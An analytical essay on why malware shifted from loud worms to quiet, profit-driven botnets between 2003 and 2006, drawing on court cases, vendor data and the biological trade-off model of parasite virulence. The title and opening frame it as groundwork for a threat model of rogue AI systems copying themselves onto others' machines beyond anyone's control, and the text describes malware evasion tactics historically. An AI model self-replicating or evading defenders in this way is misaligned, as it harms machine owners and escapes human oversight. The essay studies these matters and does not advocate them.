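# Why profit-driven malware became quiet, and whether rogue AI populations would show the same restraint

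## Malware, hosts and what it means to harm them

Malware is software that someone puts on a computer to act against the owner's interests. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines it more formally as a program that an attacker covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or undermine the secrecy, integrity or availability of the victim's systems. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from medicine. Malware is said to spread in epidemics, and a computer that carries it is called an infected host.

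Between about 2003 and 2006, the typical malware epidemic changed. Fast, conspicuous programs that crashed machines gave way to quiet ones that kept machines working. The usual explanation is that criminals had begun to earn money from infected computers and wanted them to last. If that explanation is right, it matters for a newer worry, that AI systems able to set up working copies of themselves on other people's machines might spread beyond anyone's control. Those copies would also need hosts. Whether they would have any reason to limit the harm they do to those hosts depends on whether malware really became less harmful or only harder to notice, and, if it did become less harmful, on why.

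### Worms, payloads and botnets

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) contrast it with a virus, which attaches itself to a file and needs a user to do something before it can spread, though they grant that the line between the two is blurry. The payload is whatever a worm carries besides its spreading code, and it does what the worm's author wanted done on the machine. At the time of the paper, worms most commonly carried no payload or one that did not work. A worm can still spread if its payload has a bug, but a bug in the spreading code usually stops it. Even a worm with no payload can do damage. The Morris worm of 1988 and the Slammer worm of 2003 burdened machines and networks just by copying themselves.

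A botnet is a set of infected machines, or bots, that an operator directs remotely. The operator may infect them through a worm or a misleading download. Jeanson James Ancheta, a Californian whom a US court sentenced to 57 months in prison in 2006, ran an early commercial botnet. His code sent thousands of computers to a chat channel, where they received orders to scan for more victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Botherder” Dealt Record Prison Sentence for Selling and Spreading Malicious Computer Code* (2006), he made about $3,000 from more than 30 sales of access to people who wanted to send spam or knock websites offline. He and a partner made far more from adware, software that shows the user advertisements. They collected more than $107,000 in commissions for installing it on over 400,000 machines, or about 27 cents a machine. By the FBI's account, his rental customers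 paid only four cents a bot, with a minimum order of 10,000. At such prices an operator needs many machines, and gains from any that stay infected long enough to earn money more than once.

### One infected home computer

Between 2014 and 2022, a service named 911 S5 rented out the IP addresses of home Windows PCs infected with malware. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. Some owners had infected their PCs by downloading MaskVPN, a VPN, which is a program that hides a user's location by passing traffic through another computer. Others had downloaded pirated commercial software that a distributor had bundled with the malware for a fee. Each infected PC reported to one of roughly 150 servers. A customer who rented its address could send traffic through the PC and look like an ordinary household to a bank or government office.

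These details are allegations from *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 announcement of charges against the alleged operator, YunHe Wang. According to the indictment, he made about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022 from a network associated with more than 19 million addresses. That works out to around five dollars an address, but the figure is rough because the address count goes back to 2014 and one PC can go through several addresses.

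These services, called residential proxies, have since moved to cheaper hardware, and in some cases the owner no longer has to download anything. In *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reported in November that Google and its partners had broken up a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had put the malware on the boxes itself and sold access to criminal affiliates. The malware loaded when a buyer first switched the box on.

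### Harm to the host and harm to everyone else

In biology, virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host, and formal models usually measure it as the extra death rate the infection causes. Computers have no single equivalent. Malware can slow a computer down, crash it, destroy its data, or steal the owner's money by capturing typed passwords. All of these count as virulence here because they harm the machine or the person who depends on it, but some are more likely than others to get the infection removed. If a machine crashes every hour, someone will soon fix it, whereas a machine that has leaked its owner's bank password runs as well as before, so the infection may survive until the owner works out where the money went.

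Harm to third parties is separate from harm to the host. An infected PC may send spam, relay a fraud or join a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of machines flood one target with traffic until it stops responding. Its owner may never know. In the 911 S5 case, US authorities traced 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to the network's addresses, with confirmed losses above $5.9 billion. Those losses were about sixty times what the operator allegedly earned, and almost all of them fell on people and institutions whose computers he had never infected.

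Such a network can have many customers. Google estimated that NetNut, a proxy service, drew on at least 2 million devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that 316 distinct groups of hackers and spies used machines Google suspected were NetNut's in a single week of June 2026.

A botnet can therefore have low virulence, in the sense that it spares its hosts, and still do enormous damage to others. But the two kinds of harm are not fully separate. Google's analysts warn that internet providers may flag or block the owner's legitimate traffic, and that strangers who pass through a device can reach other devices in the same home. Krebs recounts an example of the second danger, in which another botnet, Kimwolf, used a weakness in the proxy services to infect millions of television boxes almost overnight and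 then launched traffic floods of record size. Harm to others can also end an infection. Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues (2008) point out in *The Ecology of Malware* that spam and attack traffic make a botnet conspicuous to the administrators of the networks it sits on, who then start closing holes. An operator who cares only about income therefore has some reason to limit harm to third parties, but only where that harm could lead somebody back to the infected machine.

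### Stealth and low virulence

Stealth means avoiding notice, which is different from being harmless. A harmful infection can be hidden or obvious, and so can a harmless one. People often confuse stealth with harmlessness because some kinds of harm reveal the infection. According to TechTarget's *computer worm*, for example, a user typically notices a worm only when its copying uses up resources and slows or halts other tasks.

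| | Little harm to the host | Serious harm to the host |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | Popa: television boxes relay strangers' traffic | Glupteba: theft of login details from Windows PCs |
| **Visible** | Bentley's adware: unwanted advertisements | Blaster: repeated forced restarts |

Popa, the botnet behind NetNut, ran for four years on millions of television boxes. *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (Krebs, 2026) describes it as apparently built only to keep a connection open and pass traffic through it on demand. Its harm to hosts was low but not zero, given what Google found about blocked traffic and exposed home networks. Glupteba also hid, but Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* lists stealing passwords and browser cookies and mining cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware among its activities. Mining uses a lot of processor time, which may reveal the infection.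 An operator who wants to stay hidden therefore has a strong reason to limit processor use, but little reason to avoid stealing passwords, since copying them takes almost no processor time.

Robert Matthew Bentley of Florida installed adware on a corporation's computers in 2005 and 2006 and took a commission for the advertisements his victims saw, according to Virus Bulletin's *41 months plus hefty fine for botherder* (2008). Advertising that nobody sees is worth little, so the business required some visibility. But an owner can be annoyed by pop-up windows without suspecting that the machine belongs to a botnet, and adware operators still had things to hide. Ancheta varied the timing and rate of his adware downloads, and the U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its 2005 indictment that he did so to escape network administrators, security analysts and the police. When he pleaded guilty,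 the stated purpose was to avoid detection by the advertising companies that paid him for every installation.

By contrast, the 2003 worm Blaster was not subtle. It exploited a flaw that made the machine restart on infection and left it open to reinfection. Crandall and colleagues describe how a vulnerable computer might restart several times a day as a result.

### The claim about profit

The thesis is that an operator who earns from continued access to a machine loses income when the machine fails or its owner notices the infection. *Gathering "Storm" Superworm Poses Grave Threat to PC Nets*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007), gave an early version of it. The article contrasted older worms, written for fame, with Storm, a botnet built for profit. Estimates of Storm's size ran from 1 million to 50 million computers, but it did not damage or noticeably slow them because, like a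 parasite, it needed its host "intact and healthy". It did, however, attack the websites of people who studied it.

Profit does not guarantee restraint, however. Christopher Maxwell, another young Californian, ran adware botnets with two accomplices and made over $100,000 from more than half a million machines, according to Virus Bulletin's *Three years for botnet master* (2006). The prosecutors' release, *California Man Sentenced for “Botnet” Attack That Impacted Millions* (2006), lists damage to a Seattle hospital and to hundreds of military computers. Losing one hospital among half a million machines made little difference to Maxwell's income. An operator who wants profit has reason to protect the botnet as a whole, but much less reason to be careful with any particular host.

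One might still call restraint the "dominant strategy" for profit-driven malware, and the phrase has two meanings. In ordinary speech it says that restraint is the most common approach. In game theory it says much more: a strategy is dominant if it is the best choice whatever everyone else does. Write u(a, s) for an operator's income from conduct a when other operators, owners and defenders behave in manner s. Restraint is strictly dominant only if

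u(restraint, s) > u(any other conduct, s) for every possible s.

Counting infections can support the everyday claim. A single realistic s in which heavy exploitation pays better is enough to sink the strong one.

There is some reason to doubt the strong claim that restraint is a dominant strategy. Crandall and colleagues examined two years of attack records from a honeypot, a decoy system that collects malware, and found strong statistical evidence that different infections compete. Networks with Blaster were less likely than chance would predict to have the worms and botnets that used a different Windows flaw. The researchers offer two explanations and cannot tell from the data which is right. The first is that botnet operators commonly patched the hole Blaster used, to keep the machine stable and its owner unsuspecting. The second is that administrators lost patience with the constant restarts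 and locked down everything at once, which shut out the quiet botnets too. If the second explanation is right, a careful operator can lose machines because another is reckless, so how much an operator gains from restraint depends on the neighbours. Restraint could still be dominant, since a dominant strategy can yield little as long as every alternative yields less. But the strong claim fails if reckless neighbours make heavy exploitation the better choice, and they might, because an operator has little reason to spare a machine that administrators are about to clean anyway.

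The strong claim is still the one worth testing, because an argument from dominance would apply to a newcomer in any surroundings, provided the newcomer's payoffs were the same. How most criminals currently behave is weak evidence about a newcomer who may face different rivals and defences.

### Where the comparison with parasites is loose

Schneier's parasite analogy describes Storm's behaviour well but doesn't explain it well. Butler and McDaniel, in *Understanding Mutable Internet Pathogens*, remark that the behaviour of real parasites can look planned, although it evolved over countless generations. Some parasites do their hosts little damage because their less damaging ancestors left more descendants (biologists' trade-off model describes when this happens). People design malware, however, and an operator can work out that crashing machines is bad for business before losing any.

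Foresight also lets an operator abandon restraint deliberately. An operator who expects to be arrested soon has no further reason to keep hosts healthy, and Schneier worried in 2007 about what Storm's creators had planned for a second phase. Operators also differ from natural selection in that they want money and treat spreading as a means to it, whereas selection favors whatever leaves the most descendants. Only a small fraction of Storm's machines spread the worm, while most of the others waited for commands.

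Malware rarely behaves in the wild exactly as its author intended, Crandall and colleagues note. Weaver and colleagues trace Slammer's extraordinary speed to an unintended side effect of fitting the whole worm into one packet of data. Something like selection also operates, because owners and antivirus companies remove the infections they can see. The malware that remains would tend to look quiet even if no author had ever thought about the health of a host. Quiet malware is therefore weak evidence that operators hold back deliberately. Better evidence would be operators spending effort on a machine's upkeep, as those who patched the Blaster hole did.

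## The change from loud worms to quiet botnets, 2003 to 2006

Many early worms were conspicuous by accident. Their writers meant them to spread, and in at least one case to hide, but the copying used so much computer or network capacity that people noticed.

### Overload: Morris, Slammer and Sasser

Robert T. Morris's worm began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet connected about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it hid. It deleted its files from disk and kept replacing its running process, so that no single process used a suspicious amount of processor time. It also looked for other copies on the same machine, and when two met, one was supposed to shut down. But one copy in seven skipped this check and kept running. Spafford thinks this was probably the main reason that machines filled up with copies until they could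 do nothing else. At the University of Utah, the load average, a measure of how many processes are waiting for the processor, reached 100, when it was usually below 10 on such a machine at that time of night.

The unusual load alerted administrators at Berkeley to the worm soon after it reached them, and by five the next morning they had worked out interim steps to halt it. A friend whom Morris had phoned anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the overloaded network delayed them for well over a day. People disagreed afterwards about whether to call the worm destructive, since it carried no malicious payload.

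Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in database software that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. The worm was 376 bytes, small enough for a single packet, and needed no reply from its target, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Malware*, give an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds, against 37 minutes for the Code Red worm of 2001. Slammer's spread soon slowed because its copies were competing for bandwidth. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) still found that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

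Slammer's traffic alone disabled cash machines, led to cancelled flights and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre. Within an hour many sites were blocking that traffic, which eased the congestion but was too late to prevent infections. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped scanning once it had infected everything it could. If Slammer had gone silent after ten minutes, identifying it would probably have taken hours or days, and defenders might never have found many of the infected machines. Going silent would have barely reduced the worm's spread, but it only benefits an author who has a use for the machines afterwards.

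In *The End of the Worm Era*, Seltzer (2006) calls Sasser the last of the great network worms. A German student released it in 2004, on his 18th birthday. Shmatikov lists the British coast guard, Australian railways and 400 branches of Taiwan's post office among the organisations it disrupted.

MyDoom, from the same year, spread by email. One variant used search engines to find more addresses and infected 60,000 machines in eight hours. MyDoom also left a back door, a hidden way for an attacker to get into the machine later. eWeek's *Symantec Report Bares Internet Threats* describes a second worm, Doomjuice, that looked for PCs infected with MyDoom and entered through that back door. Alfred Huger of the security company Symantec said in CRN's *Windows Attacks Skyrocket, Bot Networks Breed Like Minks* that the vast majority of the Windows worms of early 2004 had a back door, for relaying spam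 or stealing card data. So criminals were already making money from loud worms, and the profit motive alone had not made the worms quiet.

### What Symantec counted

Most figures on the change come from Symantec, an antivirus company that published a threat report every six months. Its analysts rated malware from one to five, giving high ratings to threats that caused a lot of immediate damage and were hard to contain. Dean Turner, the executive editor of Symantec's report, said in ASIS International's *Nostalgic for the Days of My Doom* that the company had seen 32 category-three worms in 2004 and only six in 2005.

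That is a steep fall, but Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (March 2006) calls category three only "moderate" and includes in it malware that is spreading but "reasonably harmless and easy to contain". The ratings also give more weight to speed than to total harm. A program that slowly steals card numbers starts with a low rating, and Turner remarked that such infections become category three or four "after the fact". The drop from 32 to six is therefore good evidence of fewer sudden outbreaks, but not of less damage.

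Other Symantec figures relate more directly to money. The table combines figures from the 2005 and March 2006 editions of Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* with earlier ones from Government Technology and The Register's *The strange death of the mass mailing virus*. The percentages refer to the 50 malware samples that customers reported most.

| Period | Bots seen per day | Samples able to expose confidential data | Samples able to relay spam |
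|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2003 | – | 36% | – |
| Jan–June 2004 | rising from under 2,000 to over 30,000 | 44% | 37% |
| July–Dec 2004 | falling from over 30,000 to under 5,000 | 54% | 53% |
| Jan–June 2005 | 10,352 | 74% | 64% |
| July–Dec 2005 | 9,163 | 80%, leaving out the worm Sober.X | – |

The share of samples that could expose confidential data rose from 54% to 74% in one half-year. Symantec attributed this mainly to the spread of bots, which let an operator read whatever is on the machine. The figure measures what the malware could do, and is only weak evidence of how much anyone stole. It also doesn't measure quietness, since Netsky.P, a mass-mailing worm and one of the most reported samples of the period, recorded its victims' details for an online payment system while it filled mailboxes with copies of itself. The increase is decent evidence that malware writers wanted money.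 It also suggests that theft from the owner, one kind of virulence, was rising. Crashes seem to have become rarer, but Symantec did not count them, so this is inferred from the decline of the big worms.

Symantec's bot counts have a different weakness. Its sensors detected machines that were scanning for new victims, so they could miss a bot that only relayed spam. In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Bot Networks and Modular Code Target Enterprises*, Turner mentioned outside estimates of one to two million bots online at once, roughly 100 to 200 times Symantec's daily count. A fall in the count could mean that there were fewer bots or that fewer of them were scanning. Loud worms are much easier to count because every infected machine sends out traffic that a sensor can record. The data therefore exaggerate the worms' share of all infections and may understate how many quiet infections existed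 before 2004.

According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons of figures from Sophos, a rival vendor, new Trojans (programs that pose as something harmless and usually do not spread by themselves) outnumbered new worms by almost two to one in 2005. Yet all ten of the most common threats that year were worms, so counting new programs gives a different picture from counting what users ran into.

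### Limiting the spread

These counts cannot show whether anyone held back on purpose. The Associated Press article *Computer Virus Writers Plan Slow Spread* (2006) gives more direct evidence. Security experts told the agency that some virus writers were trying to keep their programs from spreading too fast or too widely. "If they are able to stay active longer, they make more money," said Huger. Some planted malware on vulnerable websites, removed it once it had infected enough visitors, and put it back later. High-profile threats usually lasted a day or two before defenders contained them, whereas a bot could stay active for months.

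Huger also said that one person had once controlled as many as 400,000 machines, while the average botnet now had fewer than 1,000. A record and an average are not a fair comparison, but Shmatikov's figures also show botnets shrinking. In 2003 there were 800,000 to 900,000 infected machines, in botnets of up to 100,000. By 2006 the total had grown about sixfold, to about five million, in botnets of a few thousand each. Shmatikov lists evasion as one reason for the smaller size, along with economics and ease of management.

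This is a vendor's account of what criminals were thinking, so it may not reflect their actual motives. The most convincing part is the removal of malware from websites, because the author gave up infections that would have taken no extra work. But the criminals in this account were limiting how many machines they infected, which is different from limiting what they did to each one, since a botnet of 800 PCs can still be used to empty 800 bank accounts.

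Six months earlier, Symantec had argued nearly the opposite. In its March 2006 report, it said that a malware author who wants money will probably want as many infections as possible in a short time, and that mass mailing is a good way to get them. Each account may be right about a different kind of business. Someone who rents out bots needs them to last, but a password thief may get everything worth taking on the first day.

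### Loud outbreaks after Sasser

Mass-mailing worms declined unevenly. They made up eight of Symantec's ten most reported samples in the second half of 2004, two in the first half of 2005, and eight again in the second half. Much of the rebound was due to Sober.X, a worm that appeared on 19 November 2005 and spread through emails, some of them disguised as messages from the FBI. It was the most reported sample of that half-year despite circulating for little more than a month of it. According to Sophos figures on the website of the Computer Crime Research Center, one in 44 emails carried a virus during 2005, and one in twelve did during major outbreaks.

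Copies of the Sober.X worm were due to download a further program on 6 January 2006, but the program was not there that day. Symantec's two explanations are that press coverage had given administrators time to block the download sites, and that the worm's author may have expected the police to be watching them. If either is right, the author lost the use of a very large number of machines because of publicity.

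In the first half of 2006, when people were talking about slow, careful attacks, worms still made up 38 of the 50 leading samples and 75% of the reports about those samples, according to Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (September 2006). Large botnets also returned soon afterwards, including Storm, which Schneier compared to a parasite. Some worms wrecked their hosts, as Witty did in 2004 and NotPetya in 2017.

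Network worms that infected home PCs everywhere without anyone clicking on anything did disappear, at least for some years. Any explanation of the period has to account for that and for why malware authors worked increasingly hard to avoid detection.

### Money, better defences or arrests

If money caused the change, malware authors should have become quieter wherever they had a lasting use for infected machines, whether or not those machines were well protected, and in email as well as on the network. If better defences caused it, network worms should have faded first where firewalls went up and continued where they were missing, whatever the authors wanted. If arrests caused it, authors within reach of the police should have stopped seeking publicity after well-known cases.

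The evidence for defences is the most precise. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update that turned on a firewall by default. CRN's *Symantec: Drop In Bots Due To Windows XP SP2* reports that Symantec's daily bot count fell from about 30,000 in the first half of the year to 5,000 in the second, mostly in mid-August, with a marked drop on the 19th. Most of the decline was in scanning of two network ports, one that the new firewall blocked and one that it closed to outsiders.

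In Route Fifty's *Finally, some headway in the battle for Internet security?* (2005), Huger instead attributed the same fall to user education and to internet providers that shut botnets down. Those things may have helped, but users would not all have become more careful in the same week of August. A more serious objection is that the Honeynet Project, which studies attackers with decoy machines, had just estimated that botnets held as many as a million computers. The update may have reduced scanning much more than it reduced the number of bots.

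From 16 November to 31 December 2005, Symantec also connected freshly installed computers to the internet and timed how long they lasted. Windows XP without patches fell to an attack after about an hour on average, while Windows XP with Service Pack 2 survived the whole test. Automatic attacks were evidently still common more than a year after Sasser, so the people who wrote such programs had not all turned to quieter work, but their programs could now get into fewer machines.

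The Bozori worm is a similar example from outside the laboratory. In iTnews' *Virus writers and hackers change tactics*, a consultant at the antivirus company Kaspersky says it seemed no different from Blaster or Sasser, yet it caused no global epidemic and no individual users reported it. It did hit several large corporations badly. Their firewalls guarded the border with the internet but not the thousands of machines inside, so one infected laptop that an employee brought in was enough to spread the worm.

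In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Your Next Battle Front* (2005), Alexander Gostev, also of Kaspersky, suggested that worms had declined because their writers had run out of good flaws and email attachments were better filtered. By August 2006, a shortage of flaws could no longer explain the decline. A new Windows flaw of the most dangerous kind had become public and attack programs had followed within days, but no significant worm resulted. Seltzer credits Service Pack 2 and cheap home routers, most of which block unrequested connections. He adds that only 3% of the infections Microsoft's removal tool cleaned in March 2006 were on machines with Service Pack 2, compared with 63% on older versions of XP. Those percentages depend partly on how many people ran each version, and people who install updates may be more careful, but Symantec's test has neither problem and its results are consistent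 with them.

Defences explain only part of the change. A firewall can keep a worm out, but that does not explain why anyone would remove malware from a website that is still infecting visitors. In July 2005, Symantec also saw a self-proclaimed botnet owner in a chat room advertising customised bot programs for $200 to $300, claiming that antivirus software would not recognise them. Symantec doubted the claim, but customers would be unlikely to pay for concealment unless they expected to earn money from machines that stayed infected.

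Money and defences most likely made malware quiet together. Before August 2004 a criminal could be loud and lose little, because lost machines were easy to replace and many owners never cleaned up. Later, fewer machines were open to attack and attracting attention did a criminal more harm. The AP report notes that Sasser's rapid spread set off alerts at security companies and pushed network operators to hurry their patching. That response matters to a criminal who wants to keep the infected machines, while an author who only wants to be in the news loses little if everyone cleans up the next day. On this reading, restraint required both a lasting use for the host and defenders who would otherwise take it away, and in early 2004 the threat from defenders was still weak.

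Arrests are a weak explanation for the change. German police caught Sasser's author on 7 May 2004, eight days after the worm's release and after Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward. That made it riskier to boast about a worm written for fame. But US authorities also prosecuted quiet botnet operators such as Ancheta, and ASIS International notes that the internet had always had attackers in distant places where they were hard to catch. Fear of the police may have stopped Sober.X's author from using the worm, but it did not prevent the worm's release.

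### Whether the hobbyists changed or others replaced them

The people who wrote loud worms in 2003 may have switched to quiet bots by 2006 in response to new incentives. Or they may have quit and been replaced by professionals who had different aims from the start. In the second case, we can learn much less from the record about what an attacker with other aims would do.

Observers at the time disagreed. In an interview for *Todays Hackers Code for Cash, Not Chaos* (Naraine, 2005), Marcus Sachs, the director of a volunteer centre that monitors attacks, attributed the change to both Service Pack 2 and money. He said that the mischievous "script kiddie", an amateur who runs attack code that other people wrote, had "morphed" into a skilled attacker seeking profit. Taken literally, this means that the same people moved from mischief to profit. But Sachs also thought that a newcomer might still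 release a nuisance worm to make a name, so he did not believe that everyone had made that move.

Symantec, by contrast, saw virus writers and botnet operators as two separate groups. Kevin Hogan, one of its managers, told The Register that keeping track of which bots are alive takes a lot of work, leaves less time for writing worms and calls for different skills. An operator could also get a botnet without infecting any machines, since anyone who knew its chat channel and commands could steal the machines by ordering them to move to another channel. If Symantec was right, the worm writers might have gone on much as before while other people learned to make money from the infected machines.

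Schneier (2005) wrote in *Attack Trends* that hacking had moved from a hobby pursued for notoriety to a crime pursued for money. That would be true whether the hobbyists turned to crime or criminals replaced them. Finding out which happened would require following individual malware writers over several years. Most of the writers whose names are public were caught by the police, and they may not be typical. Ancheta and Maxwell fit neither description well, since they were young men who made money from botnets but did not look much like seasoned professionals.

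Some indirect evidence suggests that newcomers were involved. The source code of Gaobot, one of the main bots, was public, and The Register describes "thousands worldwide" modifying and reposting it. Someone who wanted a botnet no longer had to spend years learning to write worms. The number of new Windows viruses and worms that Symantec recorded rose from 1,702 in the second half of 2003 to 10,992 in the second half of 2005, which could reflect an influx of new people. It could also reflect a few authors making many small changes to get past antivirus software, since a single family, Mytob, accounted for 97 new variants in June 2005.

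## How parasites come to harm their hosts more or less

Malware that stops crashing its hosts fits an old idea in medicine, that parasites become milder with time. The zoologist Gordon Ball wrote in 1943 that long-standing parasites do much less harm than newly acquired ones (quoted in The New York Times, 2022). On this view, a parasite gains nothing by killing the animal that feeds it, so a deadly parasite must be a recent arrival that has not yet adapted. Writers usually credit the idea to the pathologist Theobald Smith, but his theory was more complex than the usual account, according to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*.

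Biologists no longer accept as a general rule that parasites evolve to harm their hosts less. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* that smallpox became more virulent over the centuries. Some of the apparent support for the rule came from biased observation. People tend to overlook a new parasite that does no harm, so the new parasites they know about are worse than average, according to the course notes *Evolution of virulence, part I*. Some versions of the idea also assumed that parasites hold back for the good of their species. Natural selection does not generally work that way, because a strain that spreads faster now can replace a gentler one even if it eventually destroys the host population and itself.

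A better argument for mildness is that a host that lives longer has more time to infect others. Parasites would therefore evolve to be mild if doing less harm didn't slow their spread from day to day, but the epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May in 1982, and the biologist Paul Ewald in 1983, argued that it usually does.

### The trade-off model

A parasite makes copies of itself using its host's resources. More copies usually make the host more infectious, but they also tend to kill it sooner. Biologists use the trade-off model to find the level of harm at which one infection leads to the most new ones.

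Let v be virulence, the extra death rate that the infection causes. Let m be the host's natural death rate and g the clearance rate, at which hosts recover. All three are daily rates, so an infection ends at a total rate of m + g + v and lasts 1/(m + g + v) days on average. If an infected host causes b(v) new infections a day while all the other hosts are still uninfected, the expected number over the whole infection is

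R0 = b(v) / (m + g + v).

If b were the same at every level of virulence, R0 would be highest at v = 0 and the old belief would be right.

Pugliese's *Evolutionary dynamics of virulence* shows that when each host carries only one strain at a time, the strain with the highest R0 wins. An established strain reduces the number of uninfected hosts to 1/R0 of the original number, at which point each infection leads to exactly one more. A new strain with a higher R0 then causes more than one new infection per case, so it spreads, uninfected hosts become scarcer still, and the old strain dies out.

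To find the best virulence, suppose that b(v) = c·v^s, where c is a constant and s lies between 0 and 1. Because s is below 1, each further increase in harm adds less transmission than the one before. R0 peaks where its derivative is zero, which requires

b′(v) = b(v) / (m + g + v).

The left side is the transmission gained from slightly more harm, and the right side is the transmission lost because the infection ends sooner. For this curve b′(v) = s·b(v)/v, so b(v) cancels, leaving s/v = 1/(m + g + v). Solving for v gives

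v* = s(m + g) / (1 − s).

The constant c has also dropped out, so a parasite whose hosts meet twice as many others has the same best virulence in the long run. Many people have assumed that fewer chances to spread would by themselves make a parasite milder. Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, attribute this assumption to faulty intuition.

If s = 1/2 and m + g = 0.1 per day, the best virulence is 0.1 per day, and the average infection lasts five days instead of the ten it would last if it were harmless. If natural deaths are rare enough to ignore, nearly all of the 0.1 is clearance. When hosts start to clear the infection twice as fast, m + g rises to 0.2, and the best virulence doubles to 0.2. The parasite gains less by sparing the host, since the host will probably clear the infection soon anyway.

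The effect reverses if harm itself brings on clearance. Let the clearance rate be g + kv, where k is the extra clearance that each unit of harm provokes. The same steps give

v* = s(m + g) / [(1 − s)(1 + k)].

With m + g back at 0.1 and k = 1, the best virulence falls to 0.05. The table compares the three cases, with c set at about 1.26 so that R0 in the first case peaks at 2.

| Virulence per day | R0 with m + g = 0.1 | R0 with clearance doubled | R0 with clearance triggered by harm |
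|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

A parasite with a virulence of 0.1 faces a clearance rate of 0.2 in both of the last two columns, and its R0 is the same. But selection would push its virulence up to 0.2 in one case and down to 0.05 in the other. How often hosts clear the infection therefore matters less than whether a gentler parasite would have lasted longer. Clearance unrelated to harm favours more virulence, and clearance triggered by harm favours less. (An equivalent formula applies to a botnet operator, who can lose a machine to routine replacement or because the malware gave itself away.)

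Sabelis and Metz (2002), in *Taking Stock*, explain a similar idea in terms of control over the host. A parasite does better by multiplying fast if it is likely to lose its host to a rival or an unrelated death. They suggest that antibiotics might therefore favour more virulent bacteria, because the bacteria can spread only before treatment begins.

The best virulence need not be low. At v*, the parasite kills a share v*/(m + g + v*) of infected hosts, which equals s in the basic model. Half the hosts die of the infection in the example, and 90% would die if s were 0.9. Doubling the clearance rate leaves this share unchanged, although the deaths come twice as fast. The difference between the share and the rate matters for testing the model, because experiments often measure the share of hosts that die. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) warn in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* that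 this share can even evolve in the opposite direction to the daily death rate.

The best virulence also depends heavily on s, which biologists seldom know. With m + g at 0.1, it is about 0.01 if s is 0.1 and 0.9 if s is 0.9. If transmission rises in proportion to harm, or faster, there is no intermediate optimum and the most virulent strain spreads best.

### Evidence from rabbits, people and chickens

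The best-known test began in 1950, when Australia released the myxoma virus to kill European rabbits. In its natural South American host the virus causes little more than a lump on the skin, but the released strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from the skin of a living rabbit, so a rabbit that dies quickly infects few others. Within two years, slightly milder strains had taken over, even though people were still releasing more lethal ones. The milder strains killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports that most of the milder strains that appeared later still killed 70–95%.

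The virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues tested virus from the field on laboratory rabbits over several decades. These rabbits had not evolved alongside the virus, so the tests could show whether the virus had become milder or wild rabbits had become more resistant. The tests also showed both sides of the trade-off. According to the course notes *evolution of virulence*, rabbits survived less than 13 days with the deadliest strains and more than 50 with the mildest. But the deadlier strains also put more virus in the skin, and a mosquito's chance of picking up the infection rose in proportion to the amount there. Anderson and May calculated from such data that strains of intermediate virulence spread best.

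Sabelis and Metz list seven possible explanations for the decline, including the trade-off. Two others are that the virus may have killed so many rabbits that two strains rarely met in the same animal, and that deadly strains may have wiped out whole family groups before they could spread to the next. Ebert and Bull add that people had chosen the original strain for its extreme lethality, so its decline is little guide to how selection works within the normal range. The rabbits were also evolving. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that by the 1990s most wild rabbits given the original strain recovered without trouble, and their resistance probably drove the virus back towards higher virulence. Myxoma is therefore good evidence that a parasite can reduce its transmission by killing its host within two weeks, but weaker evidence that virulence settles at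 a predictable optimum.

The trade-off between transmission and virulence has been studied in people with HIV. During the years without symptoms, the amount of virus in a patient's blood stays fairly steady, at a level called the set-point viral load. Patients with a higher load are more infectious but die sooner. The best-known analysis, by Christophe Fraser and colleagues (2007), is one of the few examples later reviewers cite of transmission levelling off as virulence rises. In *Transmission Selects for HIV-1 Strains of Intermediate Virulence* (2011), Shirreff, Pellis, Fraser and colleagues fitted an evolutionary model to patient data and described a trade-off between infectiousness and duration of infection that appears to favour intermediate loads.

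Selection can act on viral load only if the virus influences it and passes some of that influence from one person to the next. *HIV-1 Transmitting Couples Have Similar Viral Load Set-Points in Rakai, Uganda* tested this on 97 couples in which one partner had probably infected the other. Belonging to the same couple explained 16% of the variation in viral load, and 27% among the 29 couples with strong genetic evidence of transmission. Blanquart, Wymant and colleagues (2017), in *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability in HIV-1 set-point*, later estimated that differences in the virus explained about a third of the variation in Europe.

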